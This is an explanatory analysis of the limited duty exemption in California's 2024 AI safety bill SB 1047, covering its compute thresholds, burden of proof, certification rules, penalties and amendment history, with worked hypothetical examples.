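# The limited duty exemption in California's SB 1047 and why it was dropped

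## What SB 1047 set out to do and why it had an exemption

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest artificial intelligence models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. For its first four months, the bill let developers avoid most of these duties if they certified, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no dangerous capability and was not close to having one. The bill first called this a "positive safety determination" and, from April, a "limited duty exemption". An Assembly committee removed it in June.

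In California, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside groups that propose it or campaign for it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, lists three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research non-profit; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth-led group working on AI policy. The analysis includes lost privacy, inequality and misinformation among the harms of AI, but the bill's safety duties covered only catastrophes. Other parts of the bill protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were, and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

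### Critical harms and hazardous capabilities

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which is the bill as Wiener introduced it, opened with a finding that AI without proper human control might help people to create weapons of mass destruction and weapons for cyberattack. Its definitions turned that worry into four "critical harms":

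- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that someone makes or uses;
- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model that acts autonomously in a way that would break the criminal law if a human did it;
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

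A model had a "hazardous capability" if it could be used to enable one of these harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without access to a "covered model", the bill's term for a model large enough to fall under it. Wiener and the sponsors meant this comparison to exclude information that anyone could easily find elsewhere, such as online, but the wording excluded more than that. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, gives the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The bill might not have covered this case, because the robot's maker could just as easily have used a knife.

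In another respect the definition was very wide. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data) or otherwise modified it to bring the capability out.

The exemption depended on whether a model had a hazardous capability. Strong safeguards alone would not have qualified a developer for it, because they might make a critical harm very unlikely and still leave the model with a hazardous capability.

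Both definitions changed during the year. The 5 June text narrowed the third harm to conduct that would be a crime if a human did it with the necessary mental state, and that injured someone or involved theft or property damage. Later that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dropped the term "hazardous capability" and rewrote the bill around the risk of critical harm. It also let mass casualties count under the second and third harms without a minimum dollar amount of damage.

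### Which models the bill covered

The bill sorted models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Under the bill's definition, a large computing cluster has a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, the smallest such cluster would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold. A real training run would take longer, since no cluster works at its theoretical maximum.

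No model in public use in early 2024 was known to have come close to the bill's threshold, which was ten times higher than the comparable one in the European Union's AI Act (10^25 operations). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the leading models at roughly a tenth of California's threshold, a figure it took from a blog post by the investment firm Factorial Funds. The committee considered it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, could cause a critical harm. The bill was therefore meant for the next generation of models, which nobody debating it could test.

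Until June, the bill had a performance criterion as well as a compute one. It also covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Because better training methods can let a later model match an older one with less compute, this clause would have expanded over time to cover models trained with less and less compute.

The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) dropped that clause and added a condition that the compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* quotes Wiener as saying that the aim was to focus on well-resourced developers of the most powerful models.

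The new condition pulled the opposite way from the old clause. Write C for the number of training operations and p for the price of one operation in dollars. A newly trained model was covered only if

C > 10^26 and p × C > $100,000,000.

The two thresholds coincide when p is 10^-18, meaning that a dollar buys 10^18 operations. If that price halved, a model would need 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied, and at a tenth of the price it would need 10^27. The bill adjusted the $100 million for inflation from 2026, but not for the falling price of computing. The Assembly committee noted that if the cost of a 10^26 model fell below $100 million and such models proved dangerous, the legislature might have to amend the law.

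While the performance clause stood, small developers could expect the bill to cover them eventually, so an exemption for harmless models mattered to them. After 5 June the bill covered only developers who could spend $100 million on computing for a single model, and they could better afford to comply without an exemption.

### What a covered developer had to do

Under the 5 June text, a developer without an exemption had to protect its model against theft and misuse before training began, be able to shut it down fully, follow official guidance and industry best practice, and adopt a written safety and security protocol setting out its tests and safeguards. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It had to test the model's capabilities after training and put reasonable safeguards in place before release, and it could not release the model if the risk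 was still unreasonable. A senior officer had to certify compliance each year, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division, and the developer had to report any safety incident within 72 hours. The Attorney General could sue for penalties of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a $100 million model. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) listed several of the same duties in July, so those duties remained after the exemption was dropped.

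### Compute as a proxy for danger

Several of these duties began before training, which largely explains why the bill used compute. A developer planning a training run knows roughly how many operations it will use and what they will cost, but not yet what the model will be able to do.

But compute is only a proxy for whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, and it can be wrong in either direction. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged both possibilities. Better data and designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations capable of critical harm, and the bill would not cover it. Models trained with 10^26 operations might also turn out to be completely harmless, and in five years it might make no sense to test them rigorously when far larger ones existed.

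The committee compared the amount of text used to train GPT-4 with the amount needed to change a model's behaviour through fine-tuning. A leaked and possibly unreliable figure put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens (small pieces of text). OpenAI had stated that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million of the original amount. If so little extra training can alter how a model behaves, we can't determine how dangerous it is from the size of its original training run.

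The exemption was meant for harmless models above the bill's threshold. The bill's definition of an AI model covered any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, whatever its purpose. Without the exemption, a laboratory that trained a model above the threshold on nothing but weather records would have had the same duties as the developer of a general-purpose chatbot.

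A legislature can ignore such cases and accept some wasted effort, which is defensible if the duties are light; the Assembly committee insisted that they were "not onerous". It can move the threshold as evidence comes in. That helps when a whole size class proves safe, but it can't separate two models of the same size. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would free every model between the old and new thresholds from the duties, including any dangerous ones. Or it can keep the threshold where it is and let a developer show that a particular model is harmless. Only this last approach takes account of what the individual model can do, but it requires somebody to judge that on reliable evidence.

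Wiener's bill began with the third approach. In June the committee removed the exemption and, in the same amendments, gave the Frontier Model Division power to revise the compute thresholds starting in 2027.

### Who had to prove what

Letting a developer show that its model is harmless raises the question of who has the burden of proof. The party with the burden must produce convincing evidence and loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A presumption is a rule that assigns this burden by having the law accept one fact once another is established. It is rebuttable if the other side may bring evidence to overturn it.

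Under a California Civil Code provision that the Senate Judiciary Committee listed as existing law, people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person has to prove the carelessness, normally after the harm has happened. A safety law could similarly impose duties only after the state had shown that a given model was dangerous. SB 1047 instead imposed duties once a model crossed the threshold, without requiring the government to show anything about the model. The developer could then rebut the presumption of danger by establishing that the model lacked hazardous capabilities, with a margin for safety.

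The two rules give the same result when the facts are clear, but differ when nobody knows what a model can do. In that case, the developer is exempt from the duties if the state must prove the model dangerous, but must meet them if the developer has to prove it harmless. This uncertainty was likely to be normal for models larger than any yet built, so it would have mattered a great deal who had the burden of proof.

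One argument for placing the burden of proof on developers is that they have the model, the test results and the staff who understand both. TechEquity, an advocacy group that the Assembly committee quoted, stated the general principle: "The burden of proof must lie with developers, vendors, and deployers". Another argument is the size of the harms. If the duties cost a developer $5 million (an invented figure), they are worthwhile against a $500 million harm if they lower its probability by more than one percentage point, even if nearly all covered models are harmless. The argument against is that it is hard to prove a model lacks a capability. If no available test can establish this, developers can't rebut the presumption in practice, even if it looks rebuttable on paper, and the exemption doesn't help those whose models are harmless.

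The bill eased the burden somewhat by letting a developer make the determination itself and file a certificate, rather than having to persuade an official before training. The Attorney General could sue afterwards if the determination was unreasonable, but the 5 June text did not specify which side would have to prove this in court.

### The twelve texts of the bill

LegiScan (2024), a legislation-tracking service, lists twelve successive texts of the bill, the first seven of which contained the exemption. The 8 April text still used the exemption's old name, and the 16 April text introduced the new one. The final text that the Legislature sent to the governor still included the reasonable-care standard, the negligence-law test of how a reasonably careful person would act. Bold dates mark the three turning points.

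| Date in 2024 | What the text did |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduced the bill, with the "positive safety determination" |
| 20 March | Added protection for developers who make good-faith errors |
| 8 April | Deleted the words "in 2024" from the main 10^26 test |
| **16 April** | Renamed the determination "limited duty exemption" and made seeking it optional |
| 30 April | Made further Senate amendments |
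| 16 May | Made the last amendments before the Senate passed the bill, 32 to 1 |
| 5 June | Added the $100 million condition and the "reasonable assurance" test for the exemption |
| **20 June** | Removed the exemption |
| 3 July | Made further Assembly amendments |
| **19 August** | Replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" |
| 22 August | Made the last amendments before the Assembly and Senate votes of 28 and 29 August |
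| 3 September | Enrolled the bill, the final form for the governor |

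## How the exemption worked in the text of 5 June 2024

The 5 June text was the last version of SB 1047 to contain the limited duty exemption. Section 22603 contained both the exemption and most of the duties that an exempt developer avoided. A developer could claim the exemption before training, by comparing the planned model with an existing one, or after training, based on its own tests. A developer could also choose to carry out the full duties instead.

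The exemption mattered only to developers of original models. Someone who copied an existing model, built it into other software or fine-tuned it lightly had made a "derivative model", and the duties in section 22603 stayed with the original developer. Fine-tuning that took more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original created a new model, for which the company that fine-tuned it was responsible. If the original took 2 × 10^26 operations, a second company could use up to 5 × 10^25 on fine-tuning without crossing that threshold.

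### What a developer had to establish

Both routes led to the same standard. In the California Legislature's 5 June text, the exemption applied if the developer could "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The developer had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and allow for post-training modifications, which included further training, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and combination with other software. The only definition of reasonable assurance was that it did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty".

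A rough formula shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a single number could measure how much a model helps someone to cause a particular critical harm, and that a model becomes hazardous at the value h. If the finished model scores c, modifications could add as much as u, and the safety margin is m, the developer needed reasonable assurance that

c + u + m < h.

If the threshold h is 80 and the margin is 5, a model that scores 60 qualifies when modifications could add 10 points, because the total is 75. If outside experts could add 20 points by fine-tuning the same model, the total is 85 and it does not qualify. The bill put no numbers on these quantities, and a real developer would have needed a separate calculation for each kind of harm. A low score for the finished model was not enough, because the developer also had to estimate how far other people could improve it.

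### Claiming the exemption before training

Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the first route relied on a comparison. The developer had to expect the planned model to score lower than some reference model on all relevant benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), and to have equal or lesser general capability. The reference model could be either of these:

- a noncovered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities";
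- another model that already had a limited duty exemption.

When making the comparison, the developer had to follow any applicable guidance from the Frontier Model Division and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. It also had to follow industry best practice, including the tests and precautions that developers of comparable models used.

This route rested on the idea that if a stronger model is harmless, a weaker one should be too. Once one company had done the hard work of testing, companies with weaker models would not have to repeat it. Companies at the frontier could rarely have used this route, since they train new models to beat the old ones. It suited companies that were catching up and developers of narrow models, such as a very large weather model.

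A model that is weak in general can still be dangerous, though. One trained mostly on virology data might do worse than an ordinary chatbot on every common benchmark and still give better help with a biological weapon. Under the comparison alone, it would have qualified for the exemption. The definition of the exemption would probably have excluded it, because the developer still had to give reasonable assurance specifically about hazardous capabilities. But the drafters did not say how the two provisions fitted together, so a developer could have read the comparison as sufficient in itself or as one step towards the wider standard.

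The word "manifestly" also made it harder to choose a reference model. The Assembly committee did not rule out that GPT-4, a noncovered model, could cause a critical harm, so it is hard to say that GPT-4 *manifestly* lacked hazardous capabilities. A cautious developer would have picked a weaker reference model, and fewer $100 million models could have fallen below it.

The benchmark test also had a drafting error. It referred to the benchmarks "relevant under subdivision (f)", the definition of a covered model, but the 5 June amendments had deleted the performance clause, the only part of that definition that mentioned benchmarks. Read literally, the test identified no benchmarks, so any model would have met the requirement to score lower on "all" of them, leaving only the general-capability half of the test. A court would more likely have looked to the benchmarks that developers commonly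 use.

The bill required the Frontier Model Division to issue guidance by 1 July 2026 on technical thresholds and benchmarks for exemption claims made before training. The division had to consider how much compute had gone into models with and without known hazardous capabilities, and any similar thresholds in federal law. However, courts could impose civil penalties for violations from 1 January 2026, so developers might have had to work for six months without official benchmarks.

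Even with an agreed list, "lower performance on all benchmarks" was a strict condition, because a tie on one benchmark was enough to fail. Suppose a planned model is weaker than its reference and has a 95 percent chance of scoring lower on any given benchmark. If there are 20 benchmarks and the results are independent, it has about a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of scoring lower on all of them. Real benchmark results tend to be correlated, which would raise that figure, but a long list would still have disqualified some weaker models by chance.

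### Claiming the exemption after training

A developer that couldn't or didn't want to make the comparison had to start under the full duties. Before training began, its safety and security protocol had to specify which tests and results would give reasonable assurance that the model met the standard for exemption.

The developer also had to describe in the protocol how its testing procedure:

- included fine-tuning and other modifications by outside experts who were trying to bring out hazardous capabilities;
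- allowed for post-training modifications in general;
- built in a reasonable margin for safety;
- dealt with the possibility that the model might itself help to modify models, or create new ones, in ways that produced hazardous capabilities.

All of this had to be detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. The developer had to give the Frontier Model Division a copy of the protocol, and an updated copy within 10 business days of any change.

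After training, the developer had to run capability tests under the protocol to determine whether an exemption applied. If the results met the pass mark, the exemption lifted most of the remaining duties. Otherwise, the developer remained subject to the full duties.

Fixing the pass mark before training is a strength of this route. A company that has just spent $150 million on a model has a strong incentive to accept a disappointing result, and that is harder to do when the state already holds a document defining an acceptable one. The protection was incomplete because the developer set the pass mark itself and could amend the protocol if it followed the protocol's own amendment procedure. Still, anyone investigating later could have compared the amended version with the earlier one.

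This route also rested on much stronger evidence than the comparison, because the developer was testing a model that existed. But the developer had to meet the full duties throughout training and was exempt only from those that applied afterwards.

### The certificate

The developer was to file its certificate with the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury, and did not have to wait for approval. The perjury penalty became a separate dispute. The division was to review certification reports each year, publish a summary of its findings, and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. It could also charge a fee for each certificate.

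A developer claiming the exemption before training had to specify the basis for its determination in the certificate. Presumably that meant naming the reference model and giving reasons to expect the planned model to be weaker. The developer had to file the certificate "upon determining" that the model qualified, but the bill set no deadline in days.

A certificate after training had to contain more: the basis for the developer's conclusion, the specific testing methodology, and the results. The developer also had to certify that it had complied with the whole section. The wording suggests that the developer had to submit this certificate even if it decided that no exemption applied, since it had to explain "whether" one did.

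The deadline for filing the certificate was awkwardly worded. The developer had to file "within 90 days and no more than 30 days after" starting commercial, public or widespread use. The most natural reading is that the 90 days ran from the developer's decision, and that the earlier deadline applied. On that reading, a developer that made its decision on 1 March and released the model on 10 March would have had until 9 April to file. If it held the model back until August, the certificate would have been due on 30 May.

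A model could be in public use for up to 30 days before the state received the test results behind its exemption. If the results looked poor, the developer could have withdrawn a model that was available only through its own servers. But it could not have recalled published weights (the numbers that training produces), which anyone can copy and run.

The bill required a senior officer to sign the annual certificate of compliance, but it named only "the developer" for the exemption certificates. A company could therefore have let a junior employee sign the certificate for an exemption from most of its duties.

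### Honest mistakes

Pre-training claims were forecasts, so some were bound to be wrong. The bill allowed for a "good faith error" but did not define good faith. A developer that made such an error still counted as having complied with the rules on pre-training claims if it reported the error to the Frontier Model Division within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had complied with the duties it had skipped.

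The 30 days ran from the end of training, regardless of when the developer discovered the mistake. A developer that finished training on 31 July had until 30 August, so it could not use this excuse if it first noticed the mistake in September.

A developer with a pre-training exemption also had no duty to test the finished model, because the rule requiring capability tests applied only to models without an exemption. Most companies would still have run ordinary benchmarks in the first few weeks and noticed if the model was much stronger than predicted. They would have been less likely to test whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks, which takes specialists and time. The rule on honest mistakes rewarded developers who tested promptly but did not require anyone to, which seems to me the weakest part of the design.

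It is less clear whether the rule also protected developers who claimed the exemption after training. The rule referred to errors "regarding a limited duty exemption", and the bill's definition of that term covered claims made before or after training. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff did not limit the rule to pre-training claims either when they summarised it in their April analysis. But the drafters placed it in the subdivision on pre-training claims, and a developer that met its conditions counted as complying only with "this subdivision". The remedy, complying with the pre-training duties, also makes little sense for a developer that had already carried them out. I think the better reading is that the rule did not cover exemptions claimed after training.

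Under that reading, a developer who made an honest mistake after testing would have had to rely on a separate rule about unreasonable exemptions, though not every such mistake would have been a violation.

### Unreasonable exemptions

A developer that relied on an unreasonable exemption still owed all the duties in the section. An exemption was unreasonable if the developer did not account for reasonably foreseeable risks, or for weaknesses in capability testing, and this led to an inaccurate determination.

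The bill gave a specific test for what was foreseeable. A risk or weakness was foreseeable if, by the time the developer released its model, one of the following had already identified it:

- any other developer of a comparable or comparably powerful model, through testing, risk assessment or other means;
- NIST, the Frontier Model Division, or an independent standards or testing organisation that either of them had cited.

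This test was demanding in two respects. First, the relevant date was the model's release, so a developer that claimed its exemption before a six-month training run was responsible for what others learned during those six months. Second, the test counted problems that another developer had identified, even if that developer had not published them. Under a literal reading, a company could lose its exemption because of a weakness that a competitor had found and kept secret. A court might have avoided that result by stressing the word "foreseeable", but the definition offered little support for doing so.

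A careless determination made an exemption unreasonable only if it was also inaccurate. A developer that ran poor tests on a model that was in fact harmless kept the exemption.

Wiener had already tried to clarify how these rules worked together. In a hearing transcript published by CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, he told a Senate committee that amendments agreed after the Judiciary Committee's hearing dealt with the interaction between good-faith errors and unreasonable reliance. By 5 June, the bill stated that a good-faith error reported under the 30-day rule did not make an exemption unreasonable. The results were roughly these:

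| What happened | Result |
|---|---|
| The model is harmless, but the developer tested it badly | The exemption stands |
| The model is hazardous, and the developer missed a problem that another developer had already identified | The exemption is unreasonable, and the developer owed all the duties |
| The model is hazardous, but nobody had identified the problem before release | The exemption is probably not unreasonable |
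| A pre-training claim was wrong in good faith, and the developer reported it in time and stopped operating the model | The bill excuses the developer, even if the mistake was foreseeable |

The bill had no procedure for withdrawing an exemption, even if a developer tested its model well, released it under an exemption, and learned a year later that it had a hazardous capability. The best argument that the developer's duties would have returned rests on one word in the definition. The exemption applied only if the developer "can" give reasonable assurance, and a developer that knows about the capability can't.

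### Which duties the exemption lifted

A developer that qualified for the exemption before training avoided nearly all the costs of complying with the bill. If it qualified only after training, it had already paid the compliance costs of the training phase, so the exemption relieved it only of the continuing duties.

Some duties remained, because the drafters imposed them on developers of covered models generally and made no exception for exempt ones:

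| Duty | Exempt before training | Exempt after testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, shutdown capability, safety and security protocol | Never applied | Applied until the exemption |
| Capability tests after training | No | Yes |
| Safeguards before release | No | No |
| Annual certificate of compliance | No | No |
| Periodic re-evaluation of safety measures | Yes, with little to re-evaluate | Yes |
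| Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | For some incidents | For some incidents |
| Public price schedule for commercial access | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | Yes |

The duty to re-evaluate covered the procedures, protections and safeguards a developer had put in place under section 22603. A developer with a pre-training exemption might have had none, so the duty required almost nothing of it. The duty required more of a developer exempted by the second route, although it is odd to make a company keep reviewing safeguards it no longer has to maintain.

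Incident reporting mattered more. The bill listed four kinds of incident, and developers of exempt models did not have to report one of them at all, the theft, escape or misuse of a model's weights. They still had to report any unauthorised use of a hazardous capability, and any case where the model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that materially increased the risk of someone using such a capability. These two kinds of incident are the most likely to reveal that an exemption was a mistake. The fourth kind was a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and the wording leaves it unclear whether exempt models were excluded for all such failures or only for failures of the controls on modifying a model.

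Any developer selling access to a covered model had to publish a schedule of uniform prices, and could not engage in unlawful discrimination or anticompetitive conduct in setting them. These pricing rules were unrelated to catastrophes. The whistleblower provisions required developers to tell employees working on covered models about their rights and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

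Operators of large computing clusters also kept their own duties, including having to be able to shut down their clusters in an emergency. An operator could therefore have shut down a cluster that an exempt developer was renting to train a model.

An exempt developer had no continuing obligation to prevent misuse of its model, but it kept some duties, which were mainly ways of finding out that something had gone wrong. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was therefore right about the most important duties, but it overstated the exemption when it wrote in its June analysis that an exempt model "is not subject to any of downstream requirements of the bill". The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had been closer in April. They described re-evaluation and incident reporting as continuing responsibilities, and treated only the annual certificate as limited to models without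 a positive safety determination.

### Penalties and a worked example

The bill would have capped civil penalties at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, based on average cloud prices at the time of training. The Attorney General could have sought these penalties without showing that the model had harmed anyone. A court could have ordered a model deleted only if there had been injury, theft, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety.

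A hypothetical company, Developer A, trains a frontier model in 2025 using $150 million worth of compute. It meets the bill's full duties, tests the finished model and concludes that the model has no hazardous capability. In March 2026 it releases the model under the exemption, without further safeguards.

Developer B is planning a model that will use $120 million of compute. B expects the model to do slightly worse than A's on every benchmark, so before training it claims an exemption by relying on A's exemption. B adopts no protocol and runs no tests for hazardous capabilities. It finishes training on 31 July, and the model turns out to be stronger than A's.

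If B notices the error by 30 August, it can report it, stop operating the model and put the missing protections in place. It can then test the model and perhaps claim a new exemption based on the results. If B notices in September, the 30-day rule no longer helps. Its exemption would not automatically be unreasonable, because a model can be stronger than expected and still be harmless. But B can no longer rely on the comparison that supported its claim, and it has no test results to use instead.

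In November, a court finds that A's exemption was unreasonable. Before March, a rival had discovered that a standard biology test underestimates what fine-tuned models can do. A used the test anyway, and its model has a hazardous capability.

A therefore owed the full duties all along. The maximum penalty was $15 million for a first violation, such as releasing the model without safeguards, and $45 million for a later one, such as failing to file an annual certificate. The total for both was $60 million, or 40 percent of the compute cost. The bill did not explain how to count violations, so the Attorney General might have argued for more than two.

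These sums are large compared with the cost of paperwork, but the maximum first penalty of $15 million would be only 3 percent of the loss from a $500 million critical harm. A court could also award damages, including punitive damages, to the people affected. The penalty's deterrent effect depended heavily on the chance of detection. If A saved $5 million by skipping the duties, the expected penalty would exceed the saving only if the chance of having to pay the $15 million was more than one in three.

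### Exemptions that rested on other exemptions

B's position is much harder to determine, because the 5 June text had no rule for it. B could argue that it met the conditions when it filed its certificate, because A's model was then "the subject of a limited duty exemption" and B had no way of knowing that the exemption was faulty. The Attorney General could answer that A's model had never properly qualified, so B could not base a claim on a comparison with it.

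The rule on unreasonable exemptions might have applied to B directly. It provided that "reliance on an unreasonable limited duty exemption" did not relieve "a developer" of its obligations. The drafters were probably thinking of a developer that relied on its own exemption, but the words fit B just as well, because B had relied on A's unreasonable exemption.

B's later release also counted against it. The rival's discovery was foreseeable for A because the rival made it before March, and it would have been just as foreseeable for B, which released its model months later. If B's model is hazardous, I expect a court would also find B's exemption unreasonable, with maximum penalties of $12 million for a first violation and $36 million for each later one. If B's model is harmless, the state would have a much weaker case under the rule on unreasonable exemptions.

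B might also have struggled to check A's exemption beforehand. A's test methods and results went to the Frontier Model Division, which had to publish only a summary of its findings. The bill did not require A to share its evidence with B, so B's claim could rest on test results B had never seen. The bill also did not require A or the division to warn B if A's exemption failed, and it gave B no set period to correct the problem.

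The problem grows as the chain gets longer. On the earlier scale, a model becomes hazardous at 80, modifications could add 10 points and the safety margin is 5. For simplicity, this example assumes that danger rises with general capability. Developer A's model scores 60 and qualifies with a total of 75. Developer B expects its model to score 58, but it reaches 68, for a total of 83, and B doesn't notice the problem. A third developer, C, then relies on B's exemption and correctly predicts that its own model will score 67. C's model is weaker than B's, as the comparison required, but its total is 82, which is still above the limit. Nobody has tested either B's model or C's for hazardous capabilities.

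This couldn't happen if every forecast were correct, because each model in the chain would be weaker than the one before. Even a wrong forecast is harmless if the error is no larger than the margin the first developer left. But C only had to compare its model with B's, without knowing how much of that margin B had used up. A simple fix would have been to let developers rely only on exemptions based on tests rather than forecasts, or to make them test their own models after training.

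A's exemption also affected which capabilities counted as hazardous in other developers' models. Under the revised definition in the 5 June text, a capability was hazardous if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model *that did not qualify for an exemption*. If A's exempt model could already explain some step in making a weapon, B's model with the same skill added little, so the skill was not hazardous. If A's model stopped qualifying, it no longer counted in the comparison, and the same skill in B's model could become hazardous even though B had changed nothing.

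The definition was circular when applied to A's own model. Suppose only A's model has the skill. If it qualifies for an exemption, people would still have it in a world without non-qualifying models, so the harm would be no more difficult to cause there and the skill is not hazardous. If it doesn't qualify, that world lacks it, so the harm would be more difficult to cause and the skill is hazardous. Whichever answer one assumes, the definition leads back to it. A court would presumably have asked the more sensible question of how difficult the harm would be to cause without the particular model at issue.

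## How the test for exemption changed between February and June 2024

SB 1047 was amended six times between 7 February and 5 June, and two of those rounds changed the exemption most. The 16 April amendments renamed the exemption and made seeking it optional. The 5 June amendments replaced the standard a developer had to meet. The burden of proof stayed with the developer throughout.

| | 7 February | 16 April | 5 June |
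|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Positive safety determination | Limited duty exemption | Limited duty exemption |
| Considering it before training | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |
| Standard | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | Unchanged | "Provide reasonable assurance" that there is none |
| Planned model compared with a reference model | Lower on all relevant benchmarks | Also no greater general capability | Also equal or lesser general capability |
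| Good-faith errors before training | No protection | Protected if reported in time | Protected if reported in time |
| A capability was hazardous if the harm would be significantly more difficult without | Any covered model | Any covered model | Any covered model that did not qualify for an exemption |

### The February version

Under the bill's February text, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. This test already included the margin for safety and the allowance for post-training modifications.

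The comparison that developers could use before training was easier to satisfy than in later texts, because the planned model only had to score lower than the reference model on the relevant benchmarks. A model that did badly on those benchmarks but was otherwise just as capable could have passed. The same text's definition of a covered model addressed this problem by including models that fell short on a specific benchmark but were "of otherwise similar general capability". The comparison had no such provision, so a model could be covered because of its general capability and still qualify for the determination.

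The California Legislature's text of 8 April closed this gap by also requiring the planned model to have no greater general capability than the reference model, which made the comparison harder to pass. The protection for good-faith errors, added on 20 March, made the comparison less risky to rely on, because a developer whose forecast proved wrong could now correct the error.

The 5 June text changed "does not have greater" general capability to "has an equal or lesser" general capability. The two phrases usually mean the same thing, but on a close reading the June wording was slightly stricter, because they can differ when models are hard to rank. If one model is better at chemistry and the other at programming, it may be true that neither has greater general capability, but hard to show that the planned model's capability is equal or lesser.

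### The new name

The 16 April amendments renamed the "positive safety determination" the "limited duty exemption" but kept its standard word for word, so qualifying was no easier. The new name was less likely to mislead people because it describes only the legal effect. The old name sounded like a finding that a model was safe, when the test covered only a few kinds of catastrophe. A model could have passed it and still leaked private data.

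Wiener did not explain the new name when he listed the amendments for a Senate committee a week later. The transcript, CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), also shows that Ben Golombek, representing the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to the bill's "positive safety determinations", a term the bill had just dropped.

The California Legislature's 16 April text still used the exemption's old name in the sentence on capability testing after training, even though the bill no longer defined that term. The next sentence referred to a developer "making a limited duty exemption", although a developer can only claim or qualify for one.

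Wiener fixed both sentences on 30 April or 16 May. The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2024) lists the 30 April changes as "author's amendments", meaning he proposed them himself. The correction also changed when the developer had to file its certificate and test results, from "upon making" a favourable determination to "upon determining if" an exemption applied. The state would apparently have seen the results of failed tests too, though the drafters may have meant only to tidy the language.

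### From a duty to an option

In the February text, a developer "shall determine" before training whether it could make a positive safety determination, but from 16 April the developer "may determine" whether its model qualified.

A coalition of industry groups led by the Chamber of Commerce had objected to the earlier wording. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for the 2 April hearing, quotes the coalition's argument that the bill put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" because they could not train a model without a positive determination and could not make that determination without training the model. The staff replied that developers only had to decide *whether* they could make the determination, and that those who couldn't could still train the model under the full duties. The staff expected most developers to be in that position.

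The staff were right about the text, but it was easy to misread. Even after the hearing, CalChamber (2024), the Chamber's news service, told members that the bill would require developers to make a positive safety determination before training. The change to "may determine" made that reading much harder to defend. The coalition's complaint is the most likely reason for the change, though Wiener did not mention it when he listed the amendments.

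Making this step optional relieved developers of a task that would often have been pointless. A company planning the most capable model yet built would have known that it could not pass the comparison with a weaker model. The February text still required it to make the determination and take account of all relevant guidance, and skipping this step would have broken the law even if the company met every other duty. The state would have gained little from the requirement, because a developer had to file a certificate only if its determination was positive.

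The option applied only before training. After training, a developer without an exemption still had to test its model to find out whether the model qualified for one, even if the developer was willing to carry out the full duties.

The amendments also narrowed the guidance that a developer had to follow. The February definition included standards generally recognised by academic and non-profit experts, and standards from standard-setting organisations. The coalition had complained that nobody could tell which standards would count. The 16 April text deleted both categories and limited the rest to guidance relevant to managing the risks of models that might have hazardous capabilities.

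Other changes on the same day added to the burden. The safety and security protocol now had to explain how testing dealt with the possibility of a model helping to modify or create other models. The penalty of perjury, which had applied only to exemption certificates filed before training, now also applied to those filed afterwards. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had suggested making the two consistent.

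Some of the bill's supporters wanted to go further. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told the committee that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". It asked for audits by the Frontier Model Division or by independent auditors the division certified. The 16 April text provided for an optional scheme to accredit outside auditors, but developers could still decide for themselves whether they qualified for the exemption.

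### From excluding a possibility to giving reasonable assurance

The 5 June amendments changed how confident a developer had to be. LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* (2024) lists them as author's amendments too, so this change also came from Wiener. The old and new tests, shortened to the words that matter, were:

- **Until June:** the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, or of the model coming close to one.
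- **From 5 June:** the developer had to "provide reasonable assurance" that there was no such capability and that the model would not come close to one.

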